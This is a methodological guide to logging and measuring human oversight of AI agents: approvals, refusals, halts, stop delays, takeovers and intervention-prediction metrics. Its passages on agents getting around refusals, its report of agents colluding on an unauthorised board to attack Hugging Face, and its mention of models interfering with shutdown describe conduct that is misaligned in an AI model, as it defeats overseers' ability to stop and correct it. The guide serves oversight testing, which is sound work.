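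- **Time shown** and **time decided:** two separate times, with the first left blank if no prompt appeared.
- **Reason:** the person's own words, if they gave any.
- **Outcome:** whether the action ran, and whether it succeeded.

Here is the record of a session in which the developer asked the agent to free disk space. It contains six actions and one refusal.

| | Action | Decider | Decision | Scope | Displayed | Shown | Decided | Reason | Outcome |
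|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `du -sh *` | Rule for read-only commands | Allow | All sessions | Nothing | | 10:00:03 | | Ran |
| 2 | `gzip logs/may.log` | Developer | Allow | Session, for `gzip` in `logs` | Command | 10:00:10 | 10:00:16 | | Ran |
| 3 | `gzip logs/june.log` | Grant from action 2 | Allow | Session | Nothing | | 10:00:21 | | Ran |
| 4 | `rm -r old_results` | Developer | Refuse | This call | Command, directory size | 10:00:30 | 10:00:49 | Only copy of last year's measurements | Did not run |
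| 5 | `rm -r tmp` | Developer | Allow with edit: `rm -r tmp/cache` | This call | Command, file list | 10:01:02 | 10:01:20 | `tmp/notes` still in use | Edited command ran |
| 6 | `rm -r build` | Developer | Allow | This call | Command | 10:01:31 | 10:01:33 | | Failed, no write access |

The developer made four decisions here, and two of them changed what the agent was about to do. A log with only "accept" and "reject" would record only five accepts and one rejection. The times show that the developer spent 19 seconds on the refused deletion and two on the last one. The quicker decision could have been careless, but `build` is a common name for a folder that a program can recreate, so two seconds may have been enough.

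Existing tools can supply most of these fields. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* includes an example in which the approval comes back with the approver's name. Claude Code gives its hooks the same call identifier that it writes in its events, which lets an evaluator attach their own notes to a decision. In Strands, a developer can replace the standard prompt with a function that receives the prompt's text and returns the answer, and such a function can keep the log as well:

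```python
async def ask(prompt: str) -> str:
    shown = time.time()
    answer = await ask_person(prompt)
    save(prompt=prompt, shown=shown,
         decided=time.time(), answer=answer)
    return answer
```

This captures the displayed text, both times and the person's answer. It does not capture actions 1 and 3, because the software calls the function only when it needs a person's answer. Automatic approvals therefore need a separate log. The displayed text may also contain private material, which affects who can have access to the file.

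### What the agent does after a refusal

A refusal is also a test of the agent. Suppose that after the developer refuses `rm -r old_results`, the agent proposes `find old_results -type f -delete`. The command is different, but it would destroy the same measurements. To record this, each refusal needs a link to the agent's later actions and a label for its response:

- **Stops:** the agent ends its turn.
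- **Asks:** it asks the developer what else it may delete, or why they refused.
- **Changes course:** it proposes something with a different effect, such as clearing a download cache.
- **Repeats:** it proposes the same effect again, in the same words or in another form.
- **Bypasses:** it produces the refused effect by a route that needs no approval, for example by running a script that a standing rule allows.

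Matching the text of commands catches only exact repetitions. Comparing effects is better, for instance by running each later proposal on a copy of the folder and checking whether `old_results` still exists. The check should cover the rest of the run, because an agent may attempt the refused deletion again ten steps later.

The log must also include the message that the model received. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the application can supply rejection text for a particular call, and otherwise the model gets a general message. Proposing the `find` command is much less excusable if the model was told that the directory holds the only copy of the data than if it was told only that someone said no.

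The developer's reason for refusing also affects what the agent should do next. If the developer wanted to keep everything in the directory, any further deletion there is a fault. But if they objected only to losing one summary file, they would want a narrower deletion that leaves that file alone. An evaluator who labels every second attempt as disobedience would penalise an agent that adapted correctly to the refusal.

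*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether an agent holds back after its proposal is rejected. The benchmark runs phone agents in an Android emulator and includes 64 "proactive" tasks, in which the agent gets no instruction, only the time, the place, the state of the phone and a log of the user's past behaviour. The agent can act, propose an action or stay silent. If it makes a proposal, GPT-4o plays the user and explicitly accepts or rejects it, guided by a profile that the agent cannot see. Automatic rules then check for violations such as unsafe actions after a rejection.

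The resulting "Stop" rate measures how often the agent stops trying after the user rejects its proposal. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had the best rate, 83.3%, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 75.0%. These fairly high rates are weak evidence that the agents are useful. The larger model acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action, against 70.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Chen and colleagues describe the smaller model's record in those cases as very weak. An agent with little initiative is probably more likely to stop. The rates must also be based on few cases, since a user can reject a proposal only in those of the 64 tasks where the agent asked first; five stops out of six, for example, would give 83.3%.

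The paper's example of a violation is more informative than the rates. A text message arrives from someone who says he is Bob and that this is his new number. The agent asks the user whether it should act on the message, and the user says no. The agent then labels the sender as spam and blocks the number. A check for repeated proposals would miss this because the agent took a different, worse action. The log would need to record that the agent acted again on the same message after a refusal, without asking again.

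Such violations were rare for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chen and colleagues attribute 5% of its proactive failures to them, which is a single run, since its success rates imply 20 failures. Unwarranted interventions made up 60%, or twelve runs. In their example of that fault, the agent opens a shopping app and starts browsing although nothing in the user's routine called for it. It never asks permission, so the user has no proposal to refuse. A measure of behaviour after refusal therefore leaves out the agents' most common fault here, and it has to be reported with a count of actions that the agent should have asked the user about but did not.

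In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), an agent handles errands such as booking a flight or applying for an apartment, and it must ask a simulated user before sharing certain personal details. The user consents if the service needs the detail and refuses if it does not. Because the reason for each refusal is known, the agent's next step is easier to judge. An evaluator can check whether the agent entered the refused detail in the booking form anyway. The log should also count the agent's questions, because in this benchmark an agent that asks before every step can succeed at every task while interrupting the user several times in each.

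## Recording a halt and checking that the run stopped

A halt comes while work is under way, so the log has to record both when the person asked for the stop and when the work stopped. The two times can be seconds or hours apart, and a log that ends when the agent's program does will miss anything that happens afterwards.

### What a person can stop

Suppose the developer in the earlier example sees `rm -r old_results` already running. They have at least five ways to stop it, and each should leave a different trace.

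| Stop | What it ends | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the tool call | One command; the agent can carry on | The start of the call, then a result marked as cancelled |
| Interrupt the turn | The agent's current work; the session stays open | An interruption marker, usually followed by the person's next message |
| End the run | Everything the harness controls | An end-of-run record that names a person as the cause |
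| Take over | The agent's control, for an interval | Steps with a human source, and a handback if there is one |
| Withdraw access | The agent's use of a folder, account or service | A revocation in the access logs; in the trajectory, perhaps only some failed calls |

Cancelling the command is the weakest of these because the model receives a failed result and may try the deletion again. After an interruption, it has to wait for the developer's next message.

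A takeover counts as a clean stop only if the agent has stopped working. Baumann and colleagues warn that when a person and an agent change the same file at once, the transcript can show inconsistent versions of the file and attribute lines to the wrong author. The log should therefore record when the agent paused as well as when the person started.

Withdrawn access is the easiest stop to miss, because the person acts outside the agent's interface. If the developer makes the folder read-only, the trajectory contains a "permission denied" error like any other. An evaluator who has only the trajectory would probably mistake it for a fault in the environment.

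### Halts stored as user messages

In the coding transcripts of *SWE-chat*, a halt can appear among the user's prompts as the text `[Request interrupted by user]`. The software inserts this text after the user presses a key, so a count of prompts that includes it will overstate how many the user wrote.

Suppose a developer sends four messages, two of which push back on the agent's work, and presses stop once. The pushback rate is 50%. Counting the interruption marker as an ordinary message lowers the rate to 40%. If a language model then classifies the marker as a rejection, the rate rises to 60%. Baumann and colleagues avoid both errors by classifying only the prompts that are not interruptions.

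The marker also distorts measures of effort and language. *SWE-chat* measures the number of prompt characters per committed line of code, and each marker left in the count would add 29 characters that the user did not type. In a session held in Japanese, it would add an English prompt. Baumann and colleagues remove the markers and other text that the software injects before they group prompts by topic.

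Filtering by text can catch real messages that quote the marker. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire.io, whose tool records coding sessions, and developers working on such a tool might well paste the marker into a message. Matching the whole message exactly is safer than searching for the phrase. A separate event type would be better still, with the time of the keypress, the tool call in progress and a link to the user's next message. The next message often explains the halt, so without the link an analyst may count one objection twice.

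Some halts never reach the dataset. Entire.io's tool publishes session logs together with committed code, so if a developer stops the agent and discards all its work, researchers get no log. Baumann and colleagues report an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. They estimate that the average would fall to 65.9 if these missing sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. They don't know the true share. The missing sessions probably include some of the most decisive halts, in which the person wanted nothing the agent had made.

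### Planned pauses called interrupts

"Interrupted" can mean a planned pause rather than a halt, as with the `interruptions` list in the OpenAI Agents SDK. *Agent interrupts*, a documentation page for Genkit, a toolkit for building AI applications, describes a tool that pauses itself and asks the application for input. In its example, a shell tool checks whether a command is risky and, if so, pauses, giving as the reason that the command can modify files. The turn then ends with the finish reason `interrupted`. Once a person answers, the application resumes the turn by either supplying the tool's result or running the tool again with its original input.

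AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, splits the work into separate runs. CopilotKit, which makes interface software for the protocol, says in *What Is Human-in-the-Loop (for AI Agents)?* that a run that needs a person's answer ends with an interrupt outcome instead of a completion. Each interrupt has an identifier and a reason, such as a tool call awaiting approval, and can have an expiry time. The answer starts a new run on the same thread.

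This design lets someone answer days later from another device, but it makes run counts misleading. If an agent asked for approval three times, one request at a time, got a "yes" each time and finished the job, AG-UI would record four runs, three of them with an interrupt outcome. An analyst who counted those three runs as halts would report that people stopped the agent in 75% of runs, although nobody stopped it.

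Evaluators should record who initiated the stop and group replies to planned pauses with answers to permission prompts. CopilotKit also distinguishes steering, in which a person sends the agent directions during the run without being asked. If the agent keeps working while it reads the new message, the person has corrected it but not halted it.

### Timeouts, crashes and closed windows

A trajectory that simply breaks off could have ended for many reasons, and only some of them involve a person. A set of end codes such as this one keeps them apart:

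| Code | What happened | Did a person decide to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| `completed` | The agent finished its work | No |
| `awaiting_input` | The agent or a tool paused for an answer | No |
| `user_halt` | The person using the agent stopped it | Yes |
| `operator_halt` | Someone else responsible for the system stopped it | Yes |
| `limit` | The run reached a limit on time, turns or cost | Not at that moment |
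| `automatic_halt` | A monitor or standing rule stopped it | Not at that moment |
| `crash` | The program or machine failed | No |
| `disconnected` | The window closed or the connection dropped | Unknown |
| `unknown` | The log has a start but no end | Unknown |

Suppose that 100 runs include four user halts, six timeouts, five crashes and five lost connections. A log that records them all as "incomplete" shows 20 such runs, five times the number of user halts. If someone used that count to measure how often users stopped the agent, fixing the crashes would seem to make the agent more acceptable to users.

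In one operator halt, recounted in Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the UK AISI detected unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, terminated the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The people running the evaluation stopped it because of what the agents were doing on the live internet, not because a user was dissatisfied with their work.

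An automatic halt can look like a human decision in an incident report. An opinion article in Gulf News describes an OpenAI rule for the most severe monitoring alerts, under which the company should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The pause is a human decision if a responder examines the alert and orders it, but if nobody answers the page, the pause follows from the rule alone and is evidence about staffing as much as about the agent.

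A closed window is the most ambiguous case. The person may have given up on the task or gone to lunch, or their battery may have died. The agent may also still be running, since a run on a server can continue after the browser closes. The harness should therefore use `disconnected` only to record that the connection was lost, and should record separately when the agent stopped.

A program that has crashed cannot log its own crash, so a separate process has to watch it and record the halt code. That process may not be able to determine the cause, because a developer killing the agent from another terminal can leave the same broken log as the operating system running out of memory. The table therefore needs `unknown` as well as `crash`.

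### Measuring the delay

Four times describe how a stop unfolded:

- **Signal sent:** the person presses the key or gives the order.
- **Agent loop ended:** the harness will make no more model requests or tool calls for this run. With several agents, this is the moment the last of them ends.
- **Last tool call begun:** the latest moment at which any agent in the run started an action.
- **Last outside effect:** the latest change to anything beyond the agent, such as a deleted file, a sent message or a payment.

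The stop delay by process is the time from the signal to the end of the loop. The stop delay by effect is the time from the signal to the last outside effect, or zero if nothing changed after the signal. Here is a short run in which they differ:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11.6 s | The agent calls the email tool, which puts a message in a queue |
| 12.0 s | The user presses stop |
| 12.4 s | The agent loop ends |
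| 15.1 s | The mail service sends the queued message |

The delay is 0.4 seconds if measured to when the process stops and 3.1 seconds if measured to its last effect. The agent appears to the user to have stopped almost at once, but the email they were trying to prevent still goes out.

The log should also count the tool calls that start after the stop signal. In this run the count is zero, because the agent called the email tool before the user pressed stop. But a subagent, a second agent that the first has given part of the task, might start uploading a file at 12.9 seconds and end its loop at 13.3. The count would then rise to one and the process delay to 1.3 seconds, while the delay by effect could still be 3.1 seconds. The two faults need different repairs. The email went out because the stop didn't clear the queue, and the upload would start because the stop didn't reach the subagent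 in time.

A run can still do damage after a halt even if the count of new tool calls is zero. If the developer halts the agent during `rm -r old_results`, the command has already started deleting files and may continue unless the harness also ends the shell process. For long commands, the evaluator therefore needs both the start and end times.

To measure effects, the evaluator also has to set an observation period. If they watch the mail service for one minute, they will miss a message scheduled for midnight. Others can check a result such as "no effects in the ten minutes after the signal", whereas "the agent stopped" claims more than anyone observed. The evaluator should also synchronise the clocks or record all the events on one machine. If the mail server's clock runs two seconds behind the user's laptop, the email will appear in the log at 13.1 seconds and the measured delay will be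 1.1 seconds.

Someone also has to check the state of the agent's work after the halt. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has already passed a payment instruction to another system. The business has to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be cancelled. Likewise, halting an agent that is changing customer records doesn't undo the changes it has already made. If a list of completed and unfinished effects is attached to the record of the halt, the person checking can see what they still have to undo.

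### Testing a stop

Ordinary use is a poor test of stopping, because people stop an agent at convenient moments and seldom check what happened elsewhere. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes an exercise for network operators. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending notice to a supplier and a queued account update, and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently, rather than relying on a green light on a dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the child tasks ended and the logs captured all this.

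An evaluator can check that a run stopped by using stand-in services, such as a mail server that accepts messages without delivering them. These services record when each outside effect occurs, so the measurement doesn't depend on the agent's own account. The evaluator should first run the task without a stop to confirm that the expected email reaches the server. If it doesn't, the absence of an email after a stop doesn't show that the stop worked.

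The stop should then come at different points over repeated runs:

- while the model is generating its next step
- while a command is executing
- after a tool has queued an action but before the action takes effect
- while a subagent is working and the main agent is waiting
- while a permission prompt is open

Subagents need particular attention because they are common. In *SWE-chat*, the agent delegates at least one task in 48% of Claude Code sessions. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system in which an operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service. A test that relied on the acknowledgement would pass this system. The evaluator should give each subagent its own identifier and confirm that each one has ended.

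After the stop, the evaluator should check whether the agent's credentials still work, because a restarted copy or a forgotten background task might use them even if the original program has ended. Tsipursky recommends that credentials expire at a set time and that every delegated task inherit the same limits. He would test revocation before the credentials expire. After that, the tester could easily mistake the effect of expiry for that of revocation.

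A few successful trials are weak evidence that a system stops reliably. If it stops correctly in 20 out of 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More successes in only the easy case, an idle agent with an empty queue, would lower that limit but provide little evidence about the hard cases.

A harness can stop an agent by ending its loop directly, or by sending the model a message to stop and relying on it to comply. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports controlled experiments in which models interfered with shutdowns, so an evaluator should test the two methods separately and trust the message less.

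A working stop mechanism is of little use if nobody is allowed to operate it. Financial Express also summarises *The Law of Stop* (2026), in which Oren Perez analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable stop in roughly 80% of them. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical. Incident collections select for things that went wrong, so the 80% figure doesn't estimate how often AI systems in general lack a usable stop. Still, the finding is a good reason to begin a test with the person on duty rather than an engineer who already has every permission. That person may spend time finding out whether they are allowed to stop the agent before they send the signal, so the log also needs to record the time of the alert.

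### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a 2026 article aimed especially at national security and critical infrastructure, says that organisations should deploy AI agents only after they pass a stand-down drill. In the drill, the organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that the agent can no longer access systems and has stopped all activity. According to the article, an organisation should not give its agents system access until it is sure they will obey such an order.

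A run can pass one check and fail the other, because an agent's program may end while its password still works, or the agent may lose its password but keep running and look for another way in. The four times above cover only activity, so a drill also needs a direct test of access, such as trying to log in with each of the agent's credentials.

The article also says that agents must be drilled as a team. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Stopping one of those agents would have revealed little about the rest. Showing that agents are "no longer doing anything"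 requires a view of every channel they use, including unauthorised ones like this message board. It is therefore better to monitor all network traffic from the agents' machines than a list of expected services.

If the drill is required before the agent gets access, it has to be held on simulated systems. This is sensible, since a failed drill on a live power network could do real damage, but the live system may have queues and connections that the simulation lacks. A pass should apply only to the configuration that the organisation tested. The organisation would be wise to repeat the drill with harmless actions after connecting the agent, and again whenever someone adds a tool.

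### The NCSC's advice on pulling the plug

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC tells organisations they should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC adds that, besides stopping the agent's process, organisations may need to restrict network access quickly and interrupt communication between the agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

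Each of these cuts stops something different, which is a strong argument for having more than one.

| What the operator cuts | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | New steps by that agent | Subagents in other processes, background commands, queued email |
| The link to the model | New decisions by every agent that uses the link | Commands and scripts already running |
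| Network access | New traffic out of the agent's environment | Local deletions, jobs that outside services have already accepted |
| Credentials | New logins | Sessions that a service does not recheck, accepted jobs |

Even all four together would not stop the queued email once the mail service had accepted it. The operator would also need a way to cancel jobs at the service itself.

When an operator breaks the link to the model, the agent's next request fails, and the trajectory may end with a connection error that looks exactly like one caused by an outage. The operator's action should therefore produce its own event, with a name, a time and the runs it affected. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to keep the agent's transcripts and logs from the surrounding environment, including access logs, proxy activity and network traffic, and to make the logs unalterable where possible.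 An evaluator needs the same logs to find the run's last effect on outside systems.

Two of the NCSC's other recommendations make stops easier to verify. It advises giving each agent its own identity, distinct from any human user's. If the agent shares the developer's account, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them changed a file after the stop. It also advises giving credentials the shortest viable lifetime, which limits how long an agent keeps access if revocation fails. Testing whether a run stopped "immediately" requires a specific time limit. Three seconds may be quick enough for an agent tidying a folder but far too slow for one sending payments.

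Shutting down an agent can destroy evidence, for instance if the shutdown wipes a temporary machine that held the agent's files. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask operators to set shutdown policies in advance and to preserve the model and its environment as far as an investigation requires. Before restarting any agent, operators should check that the monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also log the restart, link it to the halt, and record who approved it and the results of those checks.

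## Turning logged interventions into measures

Logs provide counts of refusals, halts and takeovers. To compare two agents or two groups of users, an evaluator has to divide each count by a denominator, ideally the number of moments at which a person could have intervened. Changing the denominator can double or halve a rate even when nobody's behaviour has changed.

### Refusals per prompt and per action

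Suppose a team's coding agent proposes 1,000 actions in a month. Standing rules approve 600 of them, the harness prompts developers to review the other 400, and the developers refuse 20. The refusal rate is 5% of prompts (20/400) or 2% of actions (20/1,000).

The developers refused 5% of the actions they were asked to approve, which was 2% of all the actions the agent proposed under those permission settings. The 2% is probably lower than the share they would have refused if they had reviewed every action, because nobody judged the 600 that were approved automatically. Neither rate measures how many harmful actions the developers let through.

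Now suppose the team adds a rule that approves 200 harmless commands the developers had always accepted. Only 200 prompts remain, so the same 20 refusals are now 10% of prompts but still 2% of actions. A manager who tracked only the rate per prompt would think the agent had become twice as bad.

The refusal rate per prompt depends partly on how many actions a person is asked about. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways of deciding on an agent's actions. In one condition, participants decided on all 18 actions. In another, a model screened the same number of actions, allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. Someone who refused exactly those seven in both conditions would have a refusal rate of 39% per prompt in the first and 70% in the second. In a third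 condition, participants wrote their own standing rules, so the number of prompts could differ from person to person.

The 93% acceptance figure for Claude Code is likewise a rate per prompt and doesn't mean people approved 93% of the agent's actions. Like any pooled count of prompts, it also gives more weight to people who see more of them, such as those who refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 22.4% of survey respondents were in this group.

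Some prompts never get an answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) specifies that a stop should withdraw every open approval request, and that the harness should then tell the model that nobody refused. If halts withdrew 15 of the team's original 400 prompts and another 25 went unanswered, the refusal rate would be 5% of prompts shown but 5.6% of prompts answered. Evaluators can report either rate if they say which one they used. A good example is *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), which tests how AI models operating a phone respond to permission pop-ups. It counts only an explicit "Allow" as a grant, keeps denials, invalid taps and navigating away in the denominator, and excludes only failed connections to the model.

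### Halts per turn, per run and per hour

Halts need a different denominator because a person can press stop at any time. Suppose the team's 1,000 actions came from 50 runs totaling 200 turns and 25 hours of agent work. Users halted ten turns in eight of those runs.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns halted | 10/200 | 5% |
| Halts per run | 10/50 | 0.2 |
| Share of runs with at least one halt | 8/50 | 16% |
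| Halts per hour of agent work | 10/25 | 0.4 |

If a faster agent did the same work in half the time and users halted it the same number of times, its hourly rate would double to 0.8. If another agent did the work in 100 longer turns with the same number of halts, its rate per turn would double to 10%. Users would not have stopped either agent more often on a given task, so rates per run are best for comparing agents on the same tasks. The hourly rate is more useful for deciding how many agents one person can supervise.

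An hour of agent work is an opportunity to halt the agent only if someone is watching. If users watched five of the 25 hours, they halted the agent twice per watched hour. Logs rarely show who was watching, so most published halt rates probably include long periods when nobody was.

Evaluators can't reliably convert one of these rates into another without the original data. Baumann and colleagues report that users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of Claude Code turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. At 4% per turn, about a third of ten-turn sessions would contain an interruption if turns were independent (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%). The share will be lower if most interruptions occur in a few sessions that went badly.

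### Four measures of a takeover

Takeovers vary in length, so counting them doesn't show how much work the person did. CowCorpus, a dataset of people working with an agent on web tasks, comes with four measures of the person's share of the work.

One of the dataset's tasks is to find a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. In an invented run of this task, the agent opens the airline's site and enters the two cities (steps 1–3). The person sets the dates (steps 4 and 5). The agent searches and filters the results (steps 6–9), and the person selects a flight (step 10).

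| Measure | Formula | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention frequency | Interventions ÷ all steps | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Intervention intensity | Human steps ÷ agent steps | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Normalised position | Average, over human steps, of step number ÷ run length | (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0)/3 = 0.63 |
| Handback rate | Interventions followed by another agent step ÷ interventions | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The researchers calculate a person's intervention frequency by dividing their total interventions across all runs by the total number of steps in those runs, so longer runs count for more. For example, a person who intervened twice in a 10-step run and twice in a 40-step run would have a frequency of 4/50 = 0.08, whereas the average of the two runs' frequencies would be 0.125.

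Frequency's denominator includes the person's own steps, during which they can't intervene because they are already in control. Someone who takes over at step 4 of a 40-step run and does the remaining 37 steps has a frequency of only 0.025. Dividing by agent steps would fix this, and would give 2/7 = 0.29 for the flight search. Intensity already uses agent steps, so frequency and intensity should always appear together.

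Position can also mislead, because halfway through a run may not be halfway through the task. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark that changes the workspace while a coding agent is working, uses nine intervention positions and notes that two agents at the same nominal position may have reached quite different states of the work. The intervention itself also affects the run's length. If a person takes over at step 4 and immediately finishes the job, the intervention's position is 1.0, the latest possible, though the person may have stepped in early.

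None of the four measures counts refusals, or halts after which the person performs no step, so an evaluator has to count these separately.

### The CowCorpus study

Twenty people, aged 20 to 30, each completed 20 web tasks with an agent, giving 400 trajectories. Ten tasks were the same for everyone and came from Mind2Web, an existing benchmark. Participants chose the other ten themselves, and 58% of these were searches for information, such as the price of a car. They used CowPilot, a browser extension that highlights each action the GPT-4o agent proposes and lets the user pause it or take over at any time. Participants could try a task up to three times and then chose which attempt to submit, so the dataset probably contains fewer failed collaborations than occurred.

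The researchers calculated the four measures for every participant and used k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into a chosen number of groups, to find four styles of supervision:

- **Takeover** users intervened seldom and late, and usually kept control.
- **Hands-on** users intervened often, with many steps of their own, and returned control some of the time.
- **Hands-off** users let the agent work almost entirely alone.
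- **Collaborative** users intervened selectively and earlier, and consistently handed control back.

These styles are plausible, and they show why an average intervention rate may not describe any individual. But k-means always returns the number of groups the researcher chooses, and splitting 20 people into four groups leaves an average of only five in each. A larger study might well find a different number of styles. The Takeover group's interventions also look late and infrequent partly because of the formulas, in which a long final takeover lowers a person's frequency and raises their position.

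The dataset's reported step counts are inconsistent. The totals are 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. The averages are 7.1 agent steps and 1.6 human steps for a standard task, and 6.1 and 0.9 for a free-form one. With 200 tasks of each kind, these averages imply 2,640 agent steps and 500 human steps. The agent figures nearly agree, but the reported human total is almost three times the implied one.

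The averages are more believable than the totals. They imply that people performed 16% of the steps, close to the 15.2% in *CowPilot* (2025), an earlier study with the same tool. The totals imply 35%. Discarded attempts are unlikely to explain the gap, because they would have raised the agent's total too. The published table also describes intensity as humans' percentage of all actions, but its values (21.63% for standard tasks and 16.06% for free-form ones) are closer to the ratio of human to agent steps in the formula. Anyone who needs to know how much work the participants did should recount the steps from the raw logs.

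### Predicting an intervention

The researchers also trained models to predict, at each step, whether the person would intervene. The model receives the history of the run, a screenshot, a text outline of the page and the agent's proposed action, and outputs whether the agent should ask the user or continue. The researchers excluded the Hands-off group because it had no interventions in this data. That left 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing, and people intervened at 37 of the test steps.

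The number of interventions each model caught and its false alarms follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Interventions caught, of 37 | False alarms | Perfect Timing Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 85.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predicts one | 14.7% | 37 | 214 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 8 | 36 | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 12 | 55 | 0.293 |
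| Gemma 27B before fine-tuning | 23.9% | 34 | 188 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B after fine-tuning | 85.3% | 8 | 8 | 0.303 |

A program that never predicts an intervention is right on 85.3% of the steps, because people left the agent alone on 214 of the 251. The fine-tuned Gemma model has the same accuracy because it catches eight interventions but also raises eight false alarms. Accuracy counts a missed intervention and a needless question as equally bad, so it can't distinguish a useful predictor from one that does nothing. The program's accuracy also rises as interventions become rarer, and would reach 99% if people intervened at 1% of steps.

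The study's headline result, an improvement of 61.4–63.4% in prediction accuracy, has this problem. The figures are percentage-point gains for Gemma (from 23.9% to 85.3%) and a smaller model, LLaVA (from 18.3% to 81.7%). Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention at most steps, and its whole gain came from predicting fewer of them. LLaVA's gain also came almost entirely from steps at which nobody intervened, and it still scored below the program that never predicts an intervention.

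The Perfect Timing Score, or PTS, is meant to reward a prediction at the right moment:

PTS = σ(C − α × the sum of d²) / σ(1)

Here C is 1 if the model predicts an intervention at the step where the person intervened, and 0 otherwise. Each d is the number of steps from an earlier false alarm to that intervention. The constant α sets the size of the penalty and is normally 0.2. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1) gives a perfect prediction a score of 1.

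If the person intervenes at step 6 and the model predicts that but also raises a false alarm at step 5, the score is σ(0.8)/σ(1) = 0.94. If the false alarm comes at step 3 instead, the score falls to σ(−0.8)/σ(1) = 0.42. Penalties for multiple false alarms add together, so a model that predicts an intervention at every step scores very low unless the person intervenes near the start.

The fine-tuned Gemma scores 0.303 on PTS and the program that never predicts an intervention scores 0, although the two tie on accuracy. But the PTS formula should give that program σ(0)/σ(1) = 0.68, which is higher than any model's score, so the researchers apparently applied a further rule to get 0. PTS also penalizes only false alarms that come before the intervention. This may be why Claude scores almost as well as the fine-tuned Gemma despite raising nearly seven times as many false alarms. Researchers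 should therefore report the number of false alarms with the score, because each one interrupts the user needlessly.

PTS also assumes that the person intervened at the best moment, although they may have noticed the error several steps late. *FLUID* (2026), a study of assistants that guide people through tasks, instead defines a window that opens when the user first needs help and closes when help is no longer useful. Help scores highest at a preferred time within the window and lower if it comes earlier or later. These scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings of the timing, compared with 0.65 for a simple check of whether the help fell inside the window. A similar comparison with people's ratings would be a good test of PTS.

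### The follow-up with 16 participants

The CowCorpus researchers then built their predictor into PlowPilot, a version of the web agent that prompts the user only when an intervention seems likely. They invited the original 20 participants back, of whom four came, and recruited 12 people who had used neither system. All 16 followed the original protocol and rated the agent on a seven-point scale for six aspects, such as whether it matched their preferences and whether they felt in control. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than the original participants' ratings of CowPilot. The average rating for whether the agent saved time apparently rose from 4.05, which is neutral, to 5.25.

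This is weak evidence for the predictor. The 12 new participants never used CowPilot, so most of the comparison is between different people at different times. The four who returned may have been those who liked the agent most. To justify combining the groups, the researchers tested for differences between them and found p-values above 0.05 on four aspects and above 0.01 on the other two. With four people in one group, such a test would detect only very large differences. A p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 would also usually count as a difference.

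The design also can't separate the effect of good timing from the effect of fewer prompts. People might have been just as pleased with an agent that asked as rarely but at random moments. A better experiment would randomly assign participants to PlowPilot, CowPilot or an agent that prompts at random moments, and would record interventions and errors as well as ratings.

### Decision time

The time a person takes to answer a prompt is easy to calculate from a good log but hard to interpret. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions through one of four interfaces. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set.

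| Interface | Median decision time | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 38.6 s | 32.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% |

In the first three rows, people took longer and approved fewer unsafe actions as they had more to read. With the consequence view, they were faster and more accurate than with the log, though the improvement in accuracy may be due to chance (adjusted estimate 7.9 percentage points, 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Quick answers can therefore come from a clear prompt as well as from a careless reader, and decision times are comparable only within one interface.

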